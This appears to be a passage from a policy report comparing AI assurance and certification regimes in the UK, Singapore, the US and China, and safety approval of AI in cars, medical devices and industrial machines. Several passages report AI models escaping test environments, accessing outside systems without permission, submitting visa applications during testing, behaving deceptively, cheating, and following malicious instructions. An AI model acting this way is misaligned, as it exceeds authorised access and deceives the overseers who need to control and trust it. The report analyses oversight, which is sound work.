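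Later events suggest that the government was too pessimistic about accrediting firms, at least for narrow tasks. Singapore accredited firms 13 months after the roadmap appeared. In August 2026 CREST, a membership body for cybersecurity companies, also launched a standard and an accreditation for firms that test the security of generative AI (Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*). Security testers could adapt methods they had used on other software for years. It would be much harder to write a single set of requirements that covers both firms that attack chatbots and firms that review hiring policies.

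### Progress since the roadmap

In June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, the UK government launched the consortium meant to build the profession. BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, chairs it, and the trade association techUK leads its industry advisory group (techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026)). The consortium's work includes the code of ethics, the skills framework and the study of what information assurers need, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*.

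The consortium has a year for this first stage, so a certification scheme is unlikely before the second half of 2027. Singapore's first five accreditations will expire in October 2027, possibly before the UK has certified anyone.

In the roadmap, the UK government also promised an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new ways to find and reduce the risks of highly capable AI. Applications for the first round were due to open in spring 2026, but it is unclear whether they did. The fund is much larger than the government's earlier Fairness Innovation Challenge, which awarded just over £500,000 to four teams for work on bias audits.

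### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who has become prime minister since the roadmap appeared, proposed an international agreement on AI on 30 November 2026. He hopes to conclude this "Manchester Compact" during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

- AI does what people want, and they can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
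- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept away from people who would misuse it.

The third aim would extend outside checks to the companies that build the most advanced models. The proposal does not define who counts as an independent expert, who would choose and pay them, or whether they would examine the models themselves or only the developers' procedures. It also does not specify what happens if a developer refuses access or fails the check. Burnham offered the AI Security Institute's help with independent evaluations, but the institute is part of the British government, so other G20 members may not regard it as independent.

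New international standards may soon fill some of these gaps, and the institute was due to publish details before the G20 meeting in Miami. A harder problem is that the experts may not know what to check. The institute says current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). An expert could confirm that a developer had followed its safety plan without knowing whether the plan was good enough.

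### Can accreditation work before test standards exist?

Critics can similarly object that, without agreed tests, accrediting a testing firm may show only that it follows an orderly procedure. Suppose two accredited firms each put 300 questions to the camera company's chatbot. One takes routine questions from the manual and reports that 97% of the answers were acceptable. The other includes misspelt questions and attempts to extract customer data, and reports 81%. Both reports are accurate, but if the firms had tested rival chatbots, a factory might buy the one given the easier test, and trust the misleading comparison more because the testers were accredited.

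The UK government largely agrees, since it expects the shortage of standards to limit what accreditation can achieve. Singapore's Starter Kit partly addresses this shortage by giving testers some common methods, but they still have to choose questions for each application.

Supporters reply that good standards come from practice, so waiting for them would be a mistake. UKAS considers collaborative experiments essential for building better assurance frameworks. The best example is Singapore, which in April 2026 proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. According to EnterpriseSG's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), the proposal builds on AI Verify, the Starter Kit and the sandbox, and is meant to make test results easier to reproduce and compare. Experience testing real chatbots probably improved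 the draft.

The reply is convincing about where draft standards come from, but testers' experience improves a standard only if they learn which faults they missed. The pilot did not collect test results, so it could not show which methods found the most faults. Accredited firms can also help shape new standards, and they have a commercial reason to favour the methods they already sell.

The AI Verify Foundation could learn more by giving all five firms the same chatbot with 20 faults planted in it. If four firms found at least 17 and the other found eight, the foundation would know which firm to question. If all five missed the same three faults, the Starter Kit would probably need a new test. Laboratories in other fields already compare results on identical samples, a practice called proficiency testing. The foundation could do the same before anyone agrees on how many mistakes a chatbot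 may make.

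## Company audits in the United States and state filing in China

Singapore and the United Kingdom are trying to establish who is competent to test AI. The United States has let developers choose who tests their systems, and six developers have agreed to hire outside auditors. In China, government offices test chatbots before companies may offer them to the public. Neither the American nor the Chinese arrangement would cover the door-handle camera.

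### What stands in for a federal certificate

No federal law in the United States sets general requirements that a certifier could check AI products against. Regulators of particular products, such as aircraft and medical devices, apply their own rules to the AI inside them. The White House (2026) proposed a national policy framework for AI, but it had not become law by July. Federal agencies tend to rely on private standards, which a 1995 law requires them to use where practical.

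NIST does not certify anyone against its risk management framework. A company can announce that it follows the framework, but no agency is responsible for checking. NIST also writes "zero drafts", early texts that it gives to standards committees to speed up their work. The first ones covered testing and the documentation of models and data sets. A certifier could use the standards that eventually result, but not the drafts.

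The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models itself. In September 2025 it compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. It found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as those running on the American models. The comparison could help a buyer choose between models, but the Center set no pass mark and issued no certificate.

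American developers give the Center access voluntarily. A presidential order of June 2026 created a 30-day review of the most capable models before release. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), the review is also voluntary, and the government cannot use it to approve or block a launch.

The Center has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. If the White House wanted a model on the market quickly, the Center could find it harder to publish a critical test result.

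Private schemes come closer to certification. AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for such agents. It covers security, safety, reliability, privacy, accountability and effects on society. AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, now offer AIUC-1 certification together with SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects its customers' data. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, writes that the joint offering includes quarterly technical tests of agents. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has a commercial interest in their success.

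Quarterly tests suit agents better than annual audits do. If an update introduces a fault at a random time, the next quarterly test comes an average of six or seven weeks later, compared with six months for an annual audit. But an agent can still do a lot of damage in six weeks, and testers will find the fault only if they repeat the right test.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Later statements name SpaceX, which owns xAI, in its place.) The two-page document applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

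Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, three of the signatories, had recently disclosed accidents in which their models went beyond their test environments. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet and accessed other organisations' systems without permission.

The Accord has four layers of controls and audits. It originally had no deadlines, but the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some on 3 December.

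| Layer | What the company promises | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and behaviour during training and use, and prevent them from hacking or accessing systems in unintended ways | Announce a plan by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
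| Outside auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes the problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, the auditors may start a month before the company has any minimum standards for them to audit. Their work also has no deadline, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, so the board committee may meet before they have found anything.

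It is also unclear what the auditor is supposed to check. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the White House described the auditor's job as "to monitor model safety". Under the Accord, the auditor only checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", which is narrower. For example, a developer might have an alarm that goes off when a model contacts more than 100 outside computers. If the alarm worked in all 50 of the auditor's tests, the auditor could truthfully report that it operates as intended, even though a model that broke into one hospital's computer would not set it off. Similarly, an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor can approve the procedures of a company that sells a bad camera.

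### What the auditors see and what follows a bad finding

The Accord leaves open several of the main terms of an audit. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces its text almost in full.

The Accord does not list what a company must show its auditor. One company could hand over a policy manual, while another could let the auditor question unreleased models and read staff messages. Anthropic has chosen fairly deep access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that it had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models. The company is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. The other five signatories do not have to give auditors similar access.

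The auditors report to the independent committee of the board. The Accord does not require the company to show the auditors' findings to its customers, the government or the public. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments of Anthropic, but the two organisations arranged this themselves.

The committee must ensure that the company has "remediated" any problems. The Accord sets no deadline for this and no penalty for failure, and it does not require the company to hold back a model in the meantime. If an auditor found in March that a model could escape its test environment, the company could release the model in April and fix the problem in June without clearly breaking its promise.

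**Choice of auditor.** Desai objects that the Accord does not define who may carry out the assessments or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. The choice is also political. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some evaluators have come under attack for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has funded much work on AI risks.

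The task force may settle some of these points. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It has also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on subjects including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

The task force has separately told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). According to a State Department spokesman, its first action came after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). Incident reports give the government some information that the audits may not, but only after something has gone wrong.

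### Grading the audits

*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" that would make such audits easier to compare. At level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At higher levels, they get more time and access and rely less on the company's word. Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors. Enforcing a treaty between rival countries might require this level.

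Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them. They also want audits to cover more than the models on sale, because a developer may use a stronger model internally for months, and thieves could steal a model that the company never releases.

If the Accord used these levels, a signatory would have to say which one its audit had reached. Customers could then tell a three-week review of selected documents from an audit in which the company gave auditors several months and access to its staff.

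The levels measure how much confidence a reader can have in an audit's findings, not how safe the company is. A level 3 audit could show with little doubt that a developer's security was very poor. If companies start to advertise their levels, buyers may well mistake "level 3" for a high safety score, much as they misread ISO 9001 certificates as statements about products. Putting the main findings beside the level would reduce this risk.

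Higher levels also have drawbacks. Auditors who can see everything may leak trade secrets or become targets for spies, and few people are qualified to do the work. These are reasons to begin with level 1, but they do not justify leaving the level unstated.

### Verification bills in California

California has come closest to requiring outside checks by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

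The law does not require an audit, so a developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by stating that it used none. A July 2025 version of the bill would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed this clause before passing it.

As introduced in 2025, a second Californian bill, SB 813, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Certification would have been voluntary, but a certified developer could have used it as a defence if an injured person sued. The bill did not become law that year.

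SB 813 would have given developers a financial reason to seek a certificate without the state requiring one. The private certifiers could also have updated their requirements faster than a legislature can amend a law. But the defence would have been valuable even if the certifier's tests were weak, so a lot would have depended on how strictly the attorney general supervised the certifiers.

### A release that OpenAI stopped

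A company's own tests can lead it to drop a release. On 28 September 2026, the day before the Accord, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had dropped its planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

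This was a costly decision in a competitive market, and OpenAI made it without a certifier, a regulator or an outside auditor. It is good evidence that internal tests are not always a formality. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. Those tests covered different behaviour from OpenAI's internal tests, so the result does not show that OpenAI had fixed every fault it found in the earlier model.

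One cancelled release also doesn't show how many unsafe models a developer's tests miss, which is the most important number. If the tests caught three unsafe models out of ten, the public might hear about those three and conclude that the tests work well, although the other seven went on sale. To estimate the number missed, an outsider would also need the test results for released models and the limits the company had set before testing. OpenAI chose its own limits and could have changed them. An auditor with sufficient access could check whether a company had relaxed a limit shortly before a model passed.

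### How a chatbot gets its filing number in China

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people need a security assessment and a filing, and in practice this includes most public chatbots. The Measures would apply if the camera company put its chatbot on a public website, but probably not if it offered the chatbot only to workers in its customers' factories.

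The procedure has six steps:

1. The company checks its training data, its model and its safety measures. It may do this itself or hire a third party.
2. It applies to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator. The application includes the assessment report, the user agreement, the rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
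3. The provincial office reviews these documents and questions the model itself through a test account. It can send the company away to make changes.
4. If the provincial office is satisfied, it passes the application to the national CAC for a further review.
5. The CAC issues a filing number and adds the service to a public list.
6. The company displays the model's name and filing number in its product and continues to monitor what the service generates.

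A company whose chatbot uses a model that already has a filing number can usually follow a shorter process and register with the provincial office. The camera company would probably do this, since it has no reason to train its own language model.

In practice, filing works much like licensing, because a company normally cannot launch a public chatbot until the CAC accepts its filing.

### The numbers in GB/T 45654-2025

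The main standard for the assessment is GB/T 45654-2025, which covers basic security requirements for generative AI services. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and largely follows a technical document that companies had used since early 2024. Unlike most of the international standards in the earlier sections, it sets pass marks.

| Check | Minimum sample | Result required |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, reviewed by people | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
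| Training data, reviewed by software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

An item or answer is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed risks. Eight of them concern violations of "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the state, damage to the country's image, terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial offences such as stealing trade secrets, and seven concern violations of people's rights, such as privacy. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful content in uses that need a high level of safety, such as medical information.

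The requirement in the last row of the table prevents a model from passing by refusing every question about China. Such a model would never give a forbidden answer, but it would be useless, so the bank of questions a model should answer includes subjects such as Chinese history, culture and politics.

The samples are large enough for fairly precise results. With 1,000 questions and a pass rate of 90%, the 95% confidence interval is about two percentage points either way. The refusal test is less precise. A model needs 285 refusals out of 300 (95%) to pass, so one that refuses only 93% of forbidden questions would still pass about 10% of the time.

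The pass marks are less strict than they look, because a service can give 100 unacceptable answers to 1,000 test questions and still pass. The questions are meant to provoke bad answers, so ordinary users should get such answers far less often, but a chatbot with 10 million users would still produce many.

The overall pass rate can also hide a failure on accuracy. The question bank must contain at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the others. A company could therefore write only 20 questions each on inaccurate and unhelpful content, which together make up 2% of a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 20 of these 40 questions. A medical chatbot that got all 20 wrong and everything else right would score 98%.

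### Who decides, and on what grounds?

The company calculates these pass rates, but the CAC and its provincial offices decide whether to accept the filing. They also test the model with their own questions, which the company does not see in advance. This is an advantage over a test the company sets for itself, because a company that trained its model on its own question bank could still fail.

The drawback is that applicants may not learn why they failed. In *China deploys censors to create socialist AI* (2024), McMorrow and Hu of the Financial Times described officials asking models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba batches of questions, many about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping. An employee of a Hangzhou AI company told them that its model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company talked to its peers, guessed what to change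 and passed on the second attempt, in a process that took months.

By the end of 2024 the CAC had accepted filings for 302 services, 238 of them that year. The public list shows which services passed, but not their scores, how many applicants failed or what questions officials asked.

### Recommended standards and voluntary certificates

The "T" in GB/T stands for the Chinese word for "recommended". Under China's Standardisation Law, companies must follow mandatory national standards, which have the prefix GB, but may choose whether to follow recommended ones. GB 45438-2025, a mandatory AI standard, has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

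A company could in theory ignore GB/T 45654 and show in some other way that its chatbot is safe. Few are likely to try, because officials review filings against the standard. Harmonised standards in the EU have a similar effect, but the EU defines that effect in law, and a European provider can go to court if an authority disregards it.

State-linked bodies also issue voluntary certificates. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, assesses AI products under its "trustworthy AI" programme. In December 2023 the China Electronics Standardisation Institute, which belongs to the same ministry, announced the first results of a conformity test for large language models. The test covered how broadly capable, intelligent and safe the models were. Models from Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and 360 passed.

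These certificates are closer to a test of whether a product works, which the filing process barely covers. They do not replace the filing, and a company can sell a filed chatbot without a certificate. As with South Korea's AI+ mark, a list of four companies that passed gives little idea of how hard the test is.

### The case for and against each system

| | White House Accord | China's filing system |
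|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Six companies that signed | Companies offering generative AI to the public |
| What is examined | Whether the company's safety controls work | Training data, the model's answers and refusals |
| Who tests | An auditor the company hires | The company or a third party, then government offices |
| Who sees the results | A committee of the company's board | The company and the regulator |
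| What a failure costs | The company has to fix the problem, with no deadline or fine | The service cannot launch; regulators can suspend one that launches anyway |

Defenders of the Accord see it as a first step. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called it "a start" that the whole industry could accept, not the limit of what the companies would do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their practices, and the Accord leaves open the possibility of turning its terms into law. One technical argument for flexibility is that nobody has a reliable test for whether a frontier model will stay under control, so a fixed pass mark could give false comfort and soon become outdated.

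Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms in part as "police yourselves". The lack of a good pass mark does not answer this criticism, because it is no reason to keep the results secret or to let each company decide what its auditor may see. The government could have set minimum terms for access and publication without choosing a single test.

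China's system has clearer rules and stronger enforcement. Its supporters can point out that the tests come before launch, that every applicant must meet the same published percentages, and that the regulator can reject a filing. An American company that ignored its auditor would face embarrassment at most, and only if someone outside the company found out.

Critics reply that the system mainly enforces censorship. The standard covers discrimination, privacy and some dangerous content, which many democratic governments also worry about. But the officials' unpublished questions focus heavily on politics, and a truthful answer about the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 would count against a chatbot. A filing number is therefore fairly good evidence that a chatbot avoids subjects the government dislikes, but very weak evidence that its medical advice is right.

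The Chinese tests also do little to address the kinds of accidents that led to the Accord. A chatbot could pass all five checks in the table and still break into another company's computers when running as an agent, because the checks cover what the model writes and not what it does with tools. An American auditor is supposed to examine this risk, but may have no way to make the company act on the findings.

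## Safety approval of AI in vehicles, medical devices, aircraft and machines

Cars, medical devices, aircraft and factory machines can injure people even without AI, and their safety rules long predate chatbots. Those rules largely assume that engineers can predict how often a part will fail, or can read the code that controls it. Neither assumption holds for a neural network, so each industry has had to adapt its methods.

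### Failure rates per hour

Suppose the camera company also sells one that monitors a metal press and stops it when a worker's hand comes too close. Stopping the press is a safety function, and functional safety is the branch of engineering that makes such functions dependable. Its general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For functions in frequent or constant use, SIL 1 requires less than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 requires less than one per 100 million hours.

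If the risk assessment for an industrial press requires safety integrity level (SIL) 3, the limit is one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, or about 1,140 years of continuous running. Engineers can't test a press for that long, so they estimate the failure rate from records of many similar parts. If the sensor, wiring and relay together fail dangerously once in a million hours, and automatic self-tests catch 95% of those faults in time to stop the press, the remaining rate is one in 20 million hours, which is within the limit.

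Ordinary software has no parts that wear out, so IEC 61508 requires careful development, with stricter methods at higher safety integrity levels. An assessor can trace a requirement such as "stop if something blocks the beam" to the lines of code that implement it. The press camera, like the door-handle camera, has no such lines, so the assessor has to rely more on tests.

The number of tests required is impractical. If a hand approaches the press ten times an hour, a limit of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours means the system can miss at most one hand in 100 million. By the formula for failure-free tests, the laboratory would need about 300 million approaches without a miss, with a realistic mix of gloves, sleeves and lighting.

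ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report, distinguishes three ways of combining AI with safety functions. The AI can be part of the safety function, as in the press camera. A conventional safety function, such as a light curtain that stops the press whenever something breaks its beams, can guard equipment that AI controls. The light curtain avoids the testing problem because the press stays safe even if the AI is wrong. AI can also help engineers design a safety function.

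### How far would a driverless car have to drive?

A driverless car cannot avoid the problem so easily, because most of what it does is recognise people and vehicles. In 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, asked whether test-driving could show that such cars were safe. Its benchmark was human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven.

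*The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that a developer would need about 275 million miles of driving without a death to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving car has a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance. A single death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

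Injuries are much more common, at 77 per 100 million miles, so the same method requires only about 3.9 million injury-free miles. A large fleet can therefore provide evidence about its injury rate fairly quickly.

The distances also seem more achievable than they did in 2016. Waymo announced in July 2025 that its cars had driven 100 million miles without a human driver. But it had changed the software during that time, and miles driven by an old version are only indirect evidence about the current one. A regulator that has to decide before the first car goes on the road has no such mileage data.

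RAND's calculation uses only the car's record on the road. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 message on a mailing list for safety engineers, objects that any developer would take many precautions, and so would have some grounds for confidence before the car drives anywhere. Suppose the developers think there is a 50% chance that their car is about as safe as a human driver, with one death per 100 million miles, and a 50% chance that it is ten times as dangerous. After 20 million miles without a death, the chance that it is about as safe as a human driver rises to about 86%. If they had started at 90%, it would rise to about 98%.

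This makes test-driving more useful, but the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If a developer's starting figure is too optimistic, the estimate will still be too optimistic after 20 million miles.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It lets an assessor examine the developer's reasons for confidence one at a time.

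Suppose a factory wants a driverless cart to carry boxes through its warehouse. The main claim is that the cart is safe enough to share the aisles with people. The developer divides this claim into three smaller ones.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The cart detects people in its path | Its neural network misses at most one person in 1,000 | 3,000 staged crossings without a miss |
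| It stops even if the network misses someone | A laser scanner without AI applies the brakes when anything comes within stopping distance | The scanner's SIL 2 certificate, and braking tests with a full load on a wet floor |
| It stays where these tests apply | Gates and a location limit keep it indoors | Inspection of the gates, and attempts to drive the cart outside |

The network alone is far less reliable than the factory needs, but the scanner makes up for many of its misses. An assessor would then look for accidents that neither would prevent. If the scanner sweeps the aisle 20 centimetres above the floor, it will detect a standing worker's legs but could miss someone leaning into the aisle from a shelf. The developer would have to add a scanner mounted higher up or show that the network is reliable in this situation.

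The main weakness of safety cases is that the developer usually writes them and wants them to succeed. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. An official review found that its safety case had missed the main dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed the aircraft was already safe. An independent assessor helps only if prepared to look for reasons the safety claim might be false.

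### Four documents for cars

Carmakers use several standards because a car can hit a pedestrian for quite different reasons.

| Document | What it deals with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electrical and electronic systems | A chip fails and the brake command never reaches the brakes |
| ISO 21448 | Danger from a system that works as designed, and from foreseeable misuse | Low sun blinds a camera that has no fault |
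| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors and weaknesses in the AI itself | The training images contained too few people in wheelchairs |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for a product that drives itself | Nobody has worked out who will notice a dirty sensor when there is no driver |

ISO 26262 has its own safety integrity levels, from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. Like IEC 61508, it works well for faults such as a failing chip. ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a fault, such as when a camera cannot see the road even though its hardware and code are working correctly.

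ISO/PAS 8800 extends both documents to AI, according to UL Solutions' *Safety-Related Systems in Road Vehicles with Artificial Intelligence*. Experts from 17 countries wrote it. The specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, covers the AI's whole life cycle, including safety requirements, data quality, ways to contain failures, and the evidence for an overall safety argument. In the wheelchair example, a carmaker would have to decide which kinds of road user the data must include, check that it includes them, and test the network on each kind.

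UL 4600 is a standard for judging whether a developer's complete safety case is coherent. It lists many hazards that the developer should consider and requires an independent assessment, but it does not set a maximum crash rate.

UL 4600 reached its third edition in 2023. ISO/PAS 8800 came out in December 2024 as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 and a month later dropped a proposed second part on general requirements. A third edition of ISO 26262 should come out in 2027, with guidance on training data and on how to apply its software rules to machine learning, according to UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262*.

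Following these standards does not by itself allow a carmaker to sell its cars. In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards. In the European Union, national authorities approve each type of car before sale.

### How an AI medical device gets US clearance

Most AI medical devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Suppose a company has a program that marks collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. The company first finds a "predicate", a similar device already legally on the market, and compares the two in purpose and technology. It then tests the program, often on stored X-rays that radiologists have labelled, and sends the comparison and test results to the FDA. If the FDA agrees that the program is "substantially equivalent" to the predicate, the company may sell it.

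The procedure does not require a trial on new patients. A company with no suitable predicate can use the De Novo route, which requires it to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The riskiest devices need a stricter review called premarket approval.

*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* reports that 1,059 of the 1,357 devices, or 78%, are for radiology. It also warns that gaps in evidence can pass from one device to the next, because the predicate, the earlier device to which a new one is compared, may itself have had little testing. If each program in a chain found one percentage point fewer collapsed lungs than its predicate, the difference could be too small for each company's study to detect. The sixth program would then find five points fewer than the first, even though every comparison looked acceptable.

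Makers of these devices can also use TS 24971-2 (ISO, 2026), which explains how to apply the usual medical risk management standard, ISO 14971, to machine learning. It excludes large language models and other generative AI, so it would cover the program that marks X-rays but not a chatbot that writes the radiologist's report.

### Updates within limits approved in advance

A company normally needs a new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. This requirement would make regular retraining slow and expensive. Since the end of 2022, US law has let companies submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, describes how the company will make and test them, and assesses their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without seeking a new clearance each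 time. The FDA finalised guidance on such plans for AI at the end of 2024, but its recommendations are non-binding, according to TechTarget.

Suppose the plan for the X-ray program allows retraining on images from other brands of scanner. The company must test every new version on 1,000 X-rays with a collapsed lung and 1,000 without, all from hospitals that supplied no training images. The lower end of the 95% interval must be at least 90% for the share of collapsed lungs detected and at least 88% for the share of X-rays without one that are correctly identified. The program must also detect at least 88% of the collapsed lungs on X-rays from portable machines, whose images tend to be less clear.

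| Version | Result | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| 2, retrained with a new scanner brand | Finds 940 of 1,000 collapsed lungs (92.4% to 95.3%) and passes 905 of 1,000 healthy X-rays (88.5% to 92.2%); finds 91% on portable machines | Release it without a new clearance |
| 3, retrained again | Finds 950 of 1,000 overall, but only 84% on portable machines | Keep selling version 2 |
| 4, which also marks broken ribs | Any result | Apply for a new clearance, because the plan does not cover this use |

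Version 3 has a better overall result than version 2, but it would be worse for patients who are too ill to go to the X-ray department. The plan therefore needs a separate limit for portable machines.

A plan like this solves much of the problem that updates cause for certificates. It resembles the EU's rule on changes that a provider planned in the original assessment, but the FDA reviews the limits before the device goes on sale. The FDA still relies on the company to run the tests honestly. The plan should limit how often the company may reuse the 2,000 X-rays.

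### What recalls show about clearance

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 FDA-cleared AI devices against recall records. Sixty devices (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement accounted for 109 of these. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for 510(k) devices in general.

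Devices whose makers reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall, with a 95% interval of 1.6 to 4.7. The estimate adjusts for company type, medical specialty and whether clearance came before 2020. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but had 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch quickly may be one reason. Another possibility is that large companies sell more units, which gives users more chances to notice a fault.

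Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Companies recalled devices without a study three times as often as those with one. But much of this difference may have other causes, such as whether the product included hardware. Companies recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of those that were software alone.

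Ren and colleagues used a statistical model to account for such differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of a recall within a year is 3.7% with a clinical study (interval 1.2% to 12.7%) and 4.9% without one (1.6% to 16.8%). The intervals overlap almost completely, so the results leave it uncertain whether the studies themselves reduce recalls. Companies that run studies may simply be more careful in other ways. The two papers also draw on largely the same devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

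Recalls are an imperfect measure of reliability. A program that misses one collapsed lung in five may stay on the market if nobody compares its answers with later diagnoses. Lee and colleagues also left out software fixes that companies did not label as recalls.

Clearance is nevertheless a weak guide to how much evidence a device has, since the FDA let companies sell the 218 devices without a study as well as the 505 with one. A hospital that wants to know how well a program works has to find the study and check whether the patients in it resemble the hospital's own.

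Better tests of the model would not catch every problem. Among the 43 recalled devices in Ren and colleagues' data, the most common problem was use that differed from what the manufacturer expected, which affected 12 devices. Hospital staff could, for example, run the X-ray program on children although the company tested it only on adults. Lee and colleagues propose clinical tests on new patients before sale, or clearances that expire unless the company supplies further data. Expiring clearances would suit AI well because some of these problems appear only when hospitals start using the device.

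### Aircraft

Aviation has some of the strictest safety targets. A failure that could destroy a large airliner should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, requires developers to trace each requirement to the code and to show that the code does nothing unintended, which they cannot do for the weights of a neural network.

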